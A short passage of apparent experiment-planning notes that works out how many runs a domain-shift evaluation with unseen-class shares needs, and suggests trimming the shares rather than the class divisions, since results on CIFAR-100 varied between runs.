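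Five class divisions, three seeds and nine targets (one without unseen samples, plus near and distant unseen classes at each of the other four shares) require 135 runs per method for each pair of domains, before the extra conditions. If that is too many, using only shares of 0%, 1% and 20% reduces the number to 75. Dropping some of the shares is better than going back to a single class division, because the best method on CIFAR-100 changed from one run to the next.
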